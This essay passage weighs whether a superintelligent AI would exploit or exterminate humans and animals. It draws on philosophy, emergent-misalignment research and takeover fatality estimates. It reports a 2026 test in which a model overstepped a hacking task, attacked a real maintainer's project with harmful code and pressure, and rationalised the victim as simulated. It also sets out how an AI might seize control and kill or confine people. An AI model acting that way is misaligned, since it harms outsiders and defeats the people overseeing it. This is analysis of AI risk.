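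This last doubt is weaker now than when it was raised. The AI agents of 2026 work in many domains at once, and in a test described below, one of them went beyond a simulated network to act against people outside it. Instrumental intelligence also seems to be enough for taking control, if it is broad enough. To outwit people, an AI has to predict them, which requires understanding their moral reasoning. But it could understand that reasoning without adopting it, just as a general can understand an enemy's plans without adopting them. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

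Their point about reflection is harder to dismiss. Few people on either side deny that a superintelligence could reason well about ethics, so the disagreement is narrower than it seems.

| Author | What they accept | What they deny |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | A superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, so far as ethics is a matter of thinking | That this would determine what it wants |
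| Müller and Cannon | Superintelligence could escape control; instrumental intelligence can serve any goal | That these two claims together show a risk to humanity's existence |
| Railton | An AI without morals is possible | That general intelligence would usually develop without moral sensitivity |
| Dung | A superintelligence might be the best of all moral reasoners and able to rethink its goals | That it would thereby have a motive to change them |

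### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon depends on the difference between an ability and a motive. Suppose the paperclip machine could write better ethics papers than any philosopher and correctly answer every question about what it ought to do. It would still choose its actions by how many paperclips they produced. If it stopped wanting paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so except in unusual circumstances it would have a reason not to change its goal, even though it could.

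People seem to revise their deepest goals, which suggests that this picture is missing something. Dung offers two possible answers. Humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection does not remove. Or people may differ from AI, whose goals come from a training process separate from its reasoning. The first answer is not very convincing, since people have starved themselves for political causes. A better answer might be that people who change their goals usually do so because of something else they already care about. Someone who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse probably already disliked animal pain and learned there how much of it meat production causes. The paperclip machine could learn the same fact but would have no reason to act on it.

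There is a philosophical argument that would close the gap between knowing and wanting. Dung credits it to Olle Häggström, and it runs as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is moral realism.)
2. An intelligent enough agent can discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. (This is a strong form of moral internalism.)
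4. So a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it.

These premises have considerable support. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% rejected internalism or leaned against it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably smaller.

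Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third premise: moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, but other motives can outweigh it. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant sense, and its desire for paperclips might outweigh any moral motivation it had.

Dung argues that the argument fails even if strong internalism is true. Philosophers have long discussed amoralists, people who understand morality but are not motivated by it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists accept that someone could teach moral philosophy brilliantly and behave with complete indifference to morality. They claim only that such a person's "I ought to" is not a genuine moral judgement, or that the person does not fully grasp the word "ought". If a machine declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, strong internalism would imply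 that the declaration was insincere, which Dung says "is not comforting".

Even if Dung is wrong about internalism, the argument still needs a reason to think that the moral truths require an AI to protect weaker beings. If those truths permit the strong to use the weak, a perfectly moral superintelligence might do so.

Intelligence might also lead to good conduct in ways other than through moral insight. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three reasons an AI might treat people well. It might benefit from doing so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare in itself. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately bring it about. Self-interest is especially poor protection against a takeover, since an AI that no longer needs human cooperation gains little by treating people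 well.

This means developers can't rely on a superintelligence's values to turn out well without deliberate effort, though it doesn't show that the system would be indifferent to weaker beings.

### A model that called an attack harmful and carried it out

A test in July 2026 exposed a similar gap between judgement and conduct in an existing model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring the model's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's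 software project and pressured the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it was mistaken, the case would be weak evidence about whether it cared. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore replayed the episode in October without internet access. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its own work from just before the attack, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and then let the model continue. Separately, they asked it what it thought of an attack.

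With about four insertions, the model answered more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it attacked no less often. With all 16 insertions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed.

They also added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It still attacked in three of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. The instruction made attacks much less common, while information that there was a real victim had no visible effect. An AI that refrains from harm mainly because someone has forbidden it would be a poor guardian of beings who cannot give it orders.

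In its written reasoning, the model often argued on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers often use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the victim was not real. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. An indifferent agent would not need excuses, so the model's training may have given it some reluctance to harm people. If so, that reluctance did not protect the maintainer. People who profit from harming others have often persuaded themselves that the victims feel little or do not matter, and an AI with a use for living beings might reason in the same way.

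Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but six of the seven models in the replay frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider 60% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 32%, and the other six models between 0% and 8%. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, while Anthropic's Opus 5 and several others mostly cited harm or the limits of the task.

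Anthropic's later models attacked far less, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the company had fixed much of the problem or the models had only become better at recognising tests. The study also covers only hacking challenges, in which a model has to break into things to succeed, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. The study is indirect evidence about superintelligence, but it shows that a model's answers to moral questions can be a bad guide to what it will do.

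### What training does to a model's regard for people

Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to be a helpful and harmless assistant, so they do not pick its values at random. The writing includes novels, letters of condolence, religious teaching and arguments against cruelty, and to predict it well a model has to represent how kind people speak and act. On this view, a language model starts out much closer to human values than a machine built only to make paperclips would. It might even keep enough concern for people to leave them alive, since that could take very little.

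An accidental discovery in 2025 suggested that an AI's concern for others could be shallow. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later work on it. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a small amount of extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and did not mention the flaw. The resulting model wrote bad code, as the researchers expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. When a user asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that humans "should be enslaved by AI". When a user said they were bored, it suggested taking expired medicine.

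The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. To find the cause, they also tried fine-tuning on secure code, and on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Neither produced the effect, so it seems to depend on the intention that the examples imply. A model that learns to harm users secretly in one way appears to learn that it is the kind of assistant that harms users.

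Several follow-ups support this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning of four openly available models strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature directly made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports a similar result from a model with 14 billion parameters. Adding one direction to the model's internal activity produced misaligned answers up to half the time, and removing it made the misalignment disappear. So the models seem to have learned a malicious character from human writing, along with kind ones, and a little training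 can make them adopt it.

Vetter and colleagues also found that harmful documents written by people did not reliably have this effect, while examples of an assistant answering a user with content derived from the same documents did. This fits the idea that the assistant is a character the model plays. A model can learn about villains without taking on the role, and problems start when its training examples show the assistant behaving like one.

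Attempts to suppress the character have had mixed results. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt removed the relevant direction throughout a light form of fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the narrow coding skill. When they instead pushed the model away from the direction during full fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51% because training overcompensated for the push.

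The evidence from emergent misalignment has limits. Betley and colleagues describe the effect as diffuse and without a goal, which is very different from a plan to enslave anyone, and the questions they selected invite revealing answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work had implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the repair depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers had corrected for length, they could make models misaligned, repair them and make them misaligned again. This weakens the idea that fine-tuning reveals a model's hidden true nature. But a model that is so easy to change in either direction gives people little assurance that it will stay kind.

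Further training in good behaviour may not work in the situations where it matters most. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that standard alignment training made a misaligned model behave safely in conversation, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent. AISI later saw a similar pattern in Mythos 5. The misalignment in the Anthropic study had developed from cheating on tasks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad character.

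The researcher Evan Hubinger has raised a related worry. Models learn from what people have written about superhuman AI, and much of it is frightening. A model that came to see itself as a superhuman AI might draw on those stories rather than the more reassuring ones about helpful assistants. If so, its good behavior today would be a poor guide to how it would behave once it was powerful.

Researchers have also studied how models value human lives. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and calculated the scores for each outcome that best predicted the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single scale of value fitted their choices better. The scores also give exchange rates between outcomes. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United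 States, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Almost nobody intended those values, and a powerful AI that acted on them would be alarming. But the method forces a choice between two options, so small differences in wording may sway a model with no real preference. The calculation then makes the pattern look like a measure of how much the model values one thing relative to another. The models also only answered questions, and Mythos 5 has shown that answers can reveal little about conduct. Taken at face value, the results suggest distorted concern rather than indifference, since GPT-4o did give positive weight to American lives.

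Human writing is also a flawed source of moral training because it records how people treat less intelligent beings. It includes arguments against cruelty, but also a vast number of recipes that treat animals as food. An AI that faithfully copied human morality, including how people treat other species, could be considerate towards its equals and still exploit everyone else. Researchers have begun to test how models respond to questions of animal welfare.

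Complete indifference therefore looks less likely for AI trained on human writing than for an agent with an arbitrary goal. But the claim that advanced AI would exploit living beings can still hold if the AI's concern for them gives way whenever it conflicts with a stronger goal. Many people, for example, are fond of animals but still eat chicken. Present evidence suggests that models' concern is roughly this unreliable, though the evidence comes from systems well short of superintelligence, and developers may learn to make the concern more reliable.

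### The argument from higher moral status

So far the question has been whether a superintelligence would respect weaker beings. Some people think that it might have no duty to. The argument takes its force from how humans justify their own conduct:

1. People may use animals for their own purposes, because people have far greater mental capacities.
2. A superintelligence would have far greater mental capacities than people.
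3. So a superintelligence may use people for its own purposes.

The gap that the second premise describes could be very large. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

A milder, related view has prominent supporters. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the ethical objections to worrying about AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think that the human form should last forever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly said that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win, and called Elon Musk a "specieist" for objecting. Sutton and Page were talking about AI replacing humans, and did not say that it would be entitled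 to farm them. That would be a further claim, because AI could deserve to replace humans without having any right to torment them.

One objection is that the first premise is false. If the capacity to suffer gives a being its claim to decent treatment, as Singer argues, then superior intelligence does not justify causing pain. People already apply this to each other, since nobody thinks a brilliant mathematician may use less gifted neighbours as servants. On this view, the argument is best read as a criticism of farming.

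Defenders of animal farming can reply that moral status has a threshold. On this view, any being that can reflect on its life, make plans and give reasons has full status, and further intelligence adds nothing. People meet the threshold, so a superintelligence could not outrank them. But the threshold leaves animals unprotected, along with infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities, unless its defenders find another reason to include these humans. A superintelligence might also propose a higher threshold, based on an ability that people lack and perhaps cannot imagine. Defenders of the human threshold would then need a reason to prefer theirs other than that they meet it.

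Even if higher moral status is possible, it may not confer a right to exploit others. It could mean that a superintelligence's life should take priority over a human's when both are at stake, but that priority would not by itself permit the superintelligence to impose severe suffering for a small gain in efficiency.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds in general, whether those minds run on neurons or transistors, and would welcome a future that humans shared with many strange kinds of mind. But they think a superintelligence might not be sentient at all. If so, it would have no welfare to weigh against anyone's suffering, however intelligent it was. They also expect that a superintelligence, sentient or not, would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing minds,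 and that if it didn't value other perspectives, it would use its power to eliminate them. Their doubt about sentience is a good reply to anyone who infers moral status from intelligence alone. Their forecast is less secure, because it depends on their belief that present methods will fail to give AI good values.

The argument could matter in practice even if it is unsound. An AI with no interest in morality would not need a justification for using people, but one that took morality seriously and had learned it from human writing would find that people often rely on the first premise. To keep the AI from drawing the same conclusion about people, developers would have to train it to give weight to suffering regardless of the sufferer's intelligence. By that standard, much of what people now do to chickens would also be wrong.

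## Whether people and animals would survive a takeover

The exploitation claim also depends on the AI letting living beings survive, and many writers on AI takeover doubt that it would. Published views range from near-certain extinction to a comfortable life under AI rule. They differ mainly over how likely an AI is to have a slight motive for sparing people, and whether that would be enough.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

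Nate Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an AI that didn't care about living beings at all would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material. The Sun holds far more energy than Earth's living things and their habitats, but the AI could use both. It could burn forests for fuel as long as they yielded more energy than it used to collect them. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI attacked no one. Soares adds that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival, and that killing them could be easier than watching them forever.

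On this view, the comparison with farming fails because farming depends on a limit of human technology. People keep cows because they can't yet rearrange a cow's atoms into something more useful. The number of horses fell sharply once cars replaced them, and those that remain are alive largely because some people like horses.

*Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) describes how quickly solar collectors could darken Earth, using a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Machines would take apart Mercury and build mirrors from it, and the mirrors would power more machines. The job would take 31 years, but the machines would move most of the material in the last four. Sunlight on Earth would barely change for 27 years, drop by a few percent in the 28th, and almost vanish by the end of the 31st. The surface would freeze within months, though the oceans would take centuries.

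Heavy industry on Earth could kill people sooner. By Drescher's figures, waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Producing that much heat would take over 90 times the energy people use today. A tenfold increase from there would add six or seven degrees, and an AI whose industry doubled every year would make that increase in less than four years.

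### The cost of sparing people

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by somewhere between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain comes from spreading into space sooner. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the AI by about a month, during which the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies out of its reach.

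A trillionth of the world's annual output is about $100. Human societies spend much more than that on things most people hardly care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI had even a faint preference about whether people lived, Christiano argues, it would outweigh the resources at stake. (A faint preference for their deaths would too.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would sacrifice very little by sparing Earth, but denies that this makes people safe. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he calculates that leaving a gap in the collectors for Earth's sunlight would take 0.000000045% of an AI's income. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who asks. This shows that people can't count on being spared just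 because the sacrifice is small. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, who thinks the AI may also have a slight motive to spare them. Strangers also don't die when Arnault keeps his $77, and most rich people would give up that much to avoid killing a neighbour.

The gap would also need upkeep. Because Earth moves, the AI would have to keep steering collectors out of the way or leave a whole ring empty. By Drescher's figures, the ring would cover about one part in 25,000 of the sphere of collectors, roughly 100,000 times as much as a gap that followed Earth. People would be safe only while the AI kept clearing away the broken collectors that would drift into either gap.

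Christiano's fractions also look less reassuring in absolute terms. An AI could reach about 4 billion galaxies, according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on life under AI rule. A billionth of that is four galaxies, and a trillionth is still hundreds of millions of stars. An AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet give people up for four more galaxies. Christiano's argument works only if the AI sets aside a share of its resources for minor concerns, however much it has. People often behave like this, but an AI that put every resource to its best use would not.

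Soares and Christiano disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Soares's argument applies only to an AI with no concern for people at all. Christiano agrees that such an AI might kill everyone for resources, but he thinks other causes of mass death are more likely:

- AI systems might fight each other. Growing a few days faster barely matters to AI systems as a group, but it could decide which of two rivals wins. Christiano considers this the likeliest cause.
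- A fairly weak AI might kill people to make its threats credible, or because it had no other way to stop them from interfering.
- An AI might be impatient, want Earth in particular for a giant data centre, or dislike people.

Overall, he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Soares expects one AI to win too quickly for long wars to occur. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but expects it to build an improved imitation and dispose of the originals. He does not claim high confidence that humanity would get no future at all, and mentions an alien zoo as one possibility. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is firmer. It treats survival as a niche scenario and calls it overwhelmingly more likely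 that AI would kill everyone.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research tried to combine these considerations into a single estimate. He describes the work as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. Every figure is conditional on a takeover having happened.

Greenblatt first considers industrial expansion and estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or expect a reward for sparing them. The reward could come from aliens it meets later, or from distant civilisations that it can never contact but whose choices it believes are linked to its own (an idea known as acausal trade).

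Greenblatt then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient. Several AI systems might be racing one another, so none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never act on such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which Greenblatt rounds to 70%.

There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much stronger motive and would spend more than a thousandth of its resources on it, which would probably overcome these obstacles. Greenblatt therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, and the product becomes 72%. Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, which slightly raises the odds of survival. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

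| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, counting extinction |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, counting extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industry has not killed everyone |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die from all causes, which adds another 26 percentage points. The expected death toll is therefore about half of humanity. This is an average over outcomes ranging from almost no deaths to extinction, not a prediction that half of humanity would die.

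Greenblatt defines "death" unusually broadly. His definition includes changing people without their consent in ways they would consider as bad as dying, such as rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. It also includes scanning people's brains and running them as computer programs, unless they would accept this on reflection. Some people he counts as dead could therefore still suffer. He also notes that his figures for deaths don't include people who stay alive but meet fates worse than death.

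The extinction estimate depends most on the 85% chance that the AI has a motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt says that an AI without one would kill everyone. The 15% chance of no motive equals his 15% chance of extinction from industry, though he does not derive one from the other. Deaths during the takeover itself affect the expected death toll more than the chance of extinction. If the takeover killed nobody, the chance of extinction would fall only to about 20%, but the expected toll would drop from a half to roughly a third.

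A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. That included 1% for concern resulting from training, 1% for deals with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% for dealings with aliens. Combined with the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning, these figures imply extinction in more than 85% of takeovers.

The commenter's best argument is that a takeover would be evidence that developers had failed to give the AI a lasting and accurate concern for people, since developers who could do that would probably have prevented the takeover. Any remaining concern would probably be distorted. The commenter imagines an AI that keeps crude simulated humans who praise it around the clock. Greenblatt can reply that partial failure is common, and that people put some value on weaker creatures even though evolution did not specifically select for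 this.

The 85% figure seems high, because an AI that had just overpowered its developers would be an unusually bad example of an AI system. But 1% for concern from training seems too low, since current models learn from human writing and show some reluctance to harm people, even if that reluctance often fails to stop them. Greenblatt has since become somewhat less optimistic, and now puts the chance that industrial expansion kills most people at about 35%. The chance that at least some people survive a takeover could reasonably be anywhere from about 10% to 75%.

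### What survival could be like

Humanity could survive a takeover even if almost everyone died. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked respondents to judge a range of outcomes, including two in which an AI saves only about a thousand people, or one in 8 million. In one, it keeps them in a space station forever. In the other, it shelters them in a bunker while its industry overheats the planet, and their descendants later resettle Earth.

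An AI might expand into space and leave Earth to its inhabitants. Disease, poverty and war would then continue much as they do now, and so would the suffering of farm animals. The AI would still have a reason to stop anyone from building a rival, so it would probably keep people under some surveillance. One commenter on Soares's essay argues that this would take few resources, since even several superintelligent guards per person need not use much more than it takes to feed that person.

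Fighting would harm both sides, so an AI and humanity might negotiate a division of resources instead. But an AI would have no selfish reason to concede more than it would lose in a war. People's needs are large compared with that loss, at least while the AI is confined to Earth. If all 8 billion people lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, their homes and towns would take up around 4% of the world's land, not counting farmland. The AI would also keep growing stronger, so it would lose less by breaking the agreement every year. A poor settlement could leave many people hungry without anyone intending it.

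*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers it likely that people would lose power but live comfortably after a takeover. They would have no say in the wider universe and receive only a sliver of its resources, though superintelligent help would make that enough for excellent lives. The essay argues that farmed animals suffer as a side effect of extracting value from them, and that a mature superintelligence would have nothing to extract from people. It compares the AI's attitude to how people would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if protecting it were safe and took almost no resources.

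Critics in the comments call this balance fragile because people would die out if the AI valued them slightly less, and would share power with it if it valued them slightly more. Others point to indigenous peoples and extinct species as evidence that humans often fail to protect the weak, and ask why an AI trained on human data would do better. The comfortable version, if it came about, would involve little human suffering, and possibly much less than there is today. About 80% of the 21 people who answered the relevant question in *Quick polls on AGI doom* did not regard disempowerment as doom. They were a tiny, self-selected group, and many philosophers of the long-term future would disagree with them because humanity would have lost nearly all its potential.

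**Captivity.** An AI might keep people in shelters, zoos or space stations, and their welfare would depend on its reasons. If it wanted them to be happy, it could make a shelter pleasant. If it kept them as specimens or to sell to aliens, it would have to look after them only as well as that purpose required. Such captivity is the outcome most like farming, because it would exploit people without any malice. Freezing people or storing scans of their brains would take fewer resources. They would feel nothing in storage, but whoever revived them would decide how they lived.

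An AI that spared people out of concern for them, the first of Greenblatt's two kinds of motive, would have a reason to treat them well, which contradicts the claim that it would not care. But it could be wholly indifferent to their welfare if it spared them for a reward, the second kind. Most of the survival scenarios that support the exploitation claim depend on such a reward or on the AI having some other use for living bodies.

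### What would happen to other animals

Most of these estimates count only human deaths. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a draft essay, criticizes writers for often treating the extinction of humanity and the extinction of all sentient life as the same event. Soares argues that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity and all other sentient life. But if the AI has a slight motive to save people, it may spare them and not other animals.

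Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, while preserving people only as computer programs might take about a trillionth. Keeping people physically alive would fall somewhere in between. Because that takes less than preserving Earth, an AI with only a very small motive to save humanity could move people into shelters and let its industry boil the oceans. Nearly all wild animals would then die, and farmed animals would survive only if the AI or the people in the shelters brought some along.

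The AI might care about animals too, which would give it more reason to choose the option that requires more resources. But the concern it learned from human writing would probably centre on people. It might also keep Earth habitable for people and spare wild animals as a side effect.

| Outcome | People | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by an indifferent AI | Die | Die | Die |
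| Shelters on a ruined Earth | Some or all live in confinement | Almost all die | Almost all die |
| People frozen or stored as scans | Feel nothing until revived | Probably die | Probably die |
| People live on a habitable Earth, with or without a settlement | Live in conditions from hardship to comfort | Remain on farms if people want them and the AI allows it | Mostly survive |
| AI kills people but cannot keep itself running | Die | Most die quickly | Mostly survive |

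The last case gets little attention. An AI might release a deadly virus and then break down because it still needed people to run power stations and make chips. Animals in closed sheds depend on people for food, water and ventilation, so most of the roughly 24 billion land animals on farms would probably die within days or weeks. They would suffer enormously, and farming would then end. According to the draft essay, predators would probably kill most domestic animals that got out, while dogs and horses might come to resemble their wild ancestors.

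Wild animals would then have Earth to themselves, possibly for hundreds of millions of years, though their numbers might not grow. The draft essay cites a cautious estimate that humanity has reduced their numbers by 5–10%, but fishing may have increased some fish populations by removing predators. The essay also cites a high estimate of about 10^18 sentient animals alive at one time, most of them tiny. At that number, reversing a 5% reduction would add about 2 million wild animals for every land animal farmed today. If insects can suffer and their lives are mostly bad, total suffering might therefore rise even as the worst farms disappeared. If only vertebrates and a few large invertebrates can suffer, the end of farming might matter more than the increase in wild animals.

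## What use an AI could have for living beings

An AI that left people and animals alive would have no reason to exploit them unless they had something it wanted. Farmers keep chickens for meat and eggs, and an AI needs neither. The claim that an AI would exploit living beings therefore depends on whether their bodies could supply anything it could not get more easily another way.

### The comparison with animals

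In a 2026 news interview, Nate Soares described a future he considers plausible, in which AI ends up "treating humans like we treat any other animal". In his account, the AI gathers power, uses up resources that people need and makes the world uninhabitable for them, without any ill will. One of the interviewers compared this to finding an ant in her kitchen and putting down poison, which she does without hatred, simply because she doesn't want ants there.

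*What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026), an article by the American animal rights group Rise for Animals, reports this exchange and goes further by warning of "human farming", in which AI would breed, hold, use and slaughter people as commodities and labour. Its two main reasons are that AI learns from human writing, which often treats lower intelligence as a justification for exploitation, and that people are building farms where AI already handles the feeding and the slaughter.

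These are reasons to think that an AI might be willing and able to farm people, but they don't explain why it would want to. Someone can own a barn and have no objection to keeping cattle, but keep none because they have no use for beef. Soares was talking about habitat loss and the interviewer about pest control, and in both cases the victims are harmed because they are in the way rather than because they are useful.

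People use animals in several ways, and only some have a counterpart for an AI.

| What people do with animals | Possible counterpart for an AI |
|---|---|
| Eat them | Almost none |
| Make them work | Human labour, until robots cost less |
| Experiment on them | Research on living bodies and minds |
| Keep them for company | Beings that an AI wants to have around because of a quirk in its goals |
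| Kill them as pests | Killing or removing people who interfere |

The closest an AI could come to using living beings as food would be using them for energy. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods to generate heat and electricity. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day gives off about 100 watts of heat, but burning the food directly would release the same amount. Covering the land that grew the food with solar panels would be better still, since panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, while most crops store about 1% or less.

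An AI could use living beings for labour, experiments, something like company, and computing with living brain tissue, which has no close precedent. It might also hold people hostage or run simulated minds, but neither depends on what a living body can do. Pest control doesn't count because it makes no use of the pests, and it usually kills them.

### Horses and chickens

New technology has had opposite effects on two kinds of animal that people use. In 1920, American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules and about 246,000 tractors. By 1954 they had about 4.1 million horses and mules and 4.69 million tractors, according to Southeast AgNet (2026), an agricultural news service.

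Working animals were expensive to feed. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape*, a history of the tractor, estimates that farm work animals ate the output of about 22% of America's harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. In 1915 their feed took up about 79 million acres, or roughly three acres per animal. Unlike a tractor, which burns fuel only when it runs, a horse also has to eat on days when it does no work.

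The number of chickens went up instead. Chickens make up most of the land animals that people kill for meat, a total that rose about sevenfold between 1970 and 2020. Farmers wanted horses for their pulling power, which engines can also supply. They want chickens for their flesh and eggs, which for a long time nothing else could supply, so inventions made each chicken cheaper instead of making chickens unnecessary. Synthetic vitamin D let farmers raise the birds without sunlight, and antibiotics let them pack the birds closer together. Breeders produced chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk.

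So exploitation of this kind tends to end once a substitute supplies what the exploiter wants at a lower cost, including upkeep. But American farms still had millions of horses and mules in 1954, and some people will probably keep eating real beef after a synthetic version costs less.

A partial substitute for labour can also make exploitation worse. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, made it much cheaper to separate cotton fibre from seeds, but people still had to pick the cotton. Planters grew far more of it, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. An AI that had automated most but not all jobs could have a similar reason to use more workers for the rest.

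### Not evil, just lazy

In 2017 Ben West turned this pattern into an argument for optimism about the future. West had expected the future to be bad, largely because of factory farming, until a friend talked him out of it. The friend's argument went roughly as follows:

1. People are generally "not evil, just lazy". They cause suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want.
2. The most efficient ways of doing things don't seem to involve suffering. A machine can plough a field or harvest cocoa without feeling anything.
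3. As technology improves, people will therefore move towards methods that cause no suffering.
4. Most people will also make a small effort to reduce suffering, and technology keeps reducing the effort required.
5. So the future will contain less suffering.

West was writing about people, but most of the argument also applies to an indifferent AI, which would have no more wish to cause pain than a lazy person has. The fourth step might not apply, but the conclusion that the AI would stop using living beings doesn't depend on it, because the AI would replace them simply to save resources.

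The usual objection is that the second step rests on a coincidence. Machines replaced horses because horses are slow, get tired and need pasture. A horse that felt nothing would have had the same faults, so suffering didn't make horses inefficient. Future beings might suffer without having those faults, and their suffering might even be useful. West has since become more worried about that possibility.

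This is a strong objection to the argument about digital minds. It is much weaker against the argument about living bodies, which will still get tired and need food whatever they feel. The cotton gin is a bigger problem for West, because it shows that the move to painless methods can take generations and that suffering can increase enormously along the way.

### Why people would rarely be the best tool

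In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares challenge the hope that an AI would keep people because it liked something about them. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber thought an AI that valued simplicity would love humans because they are good at simplifying. The AI company xAI has planned to make its systems care about truth and curiosity, hoping they would then find people interesting.

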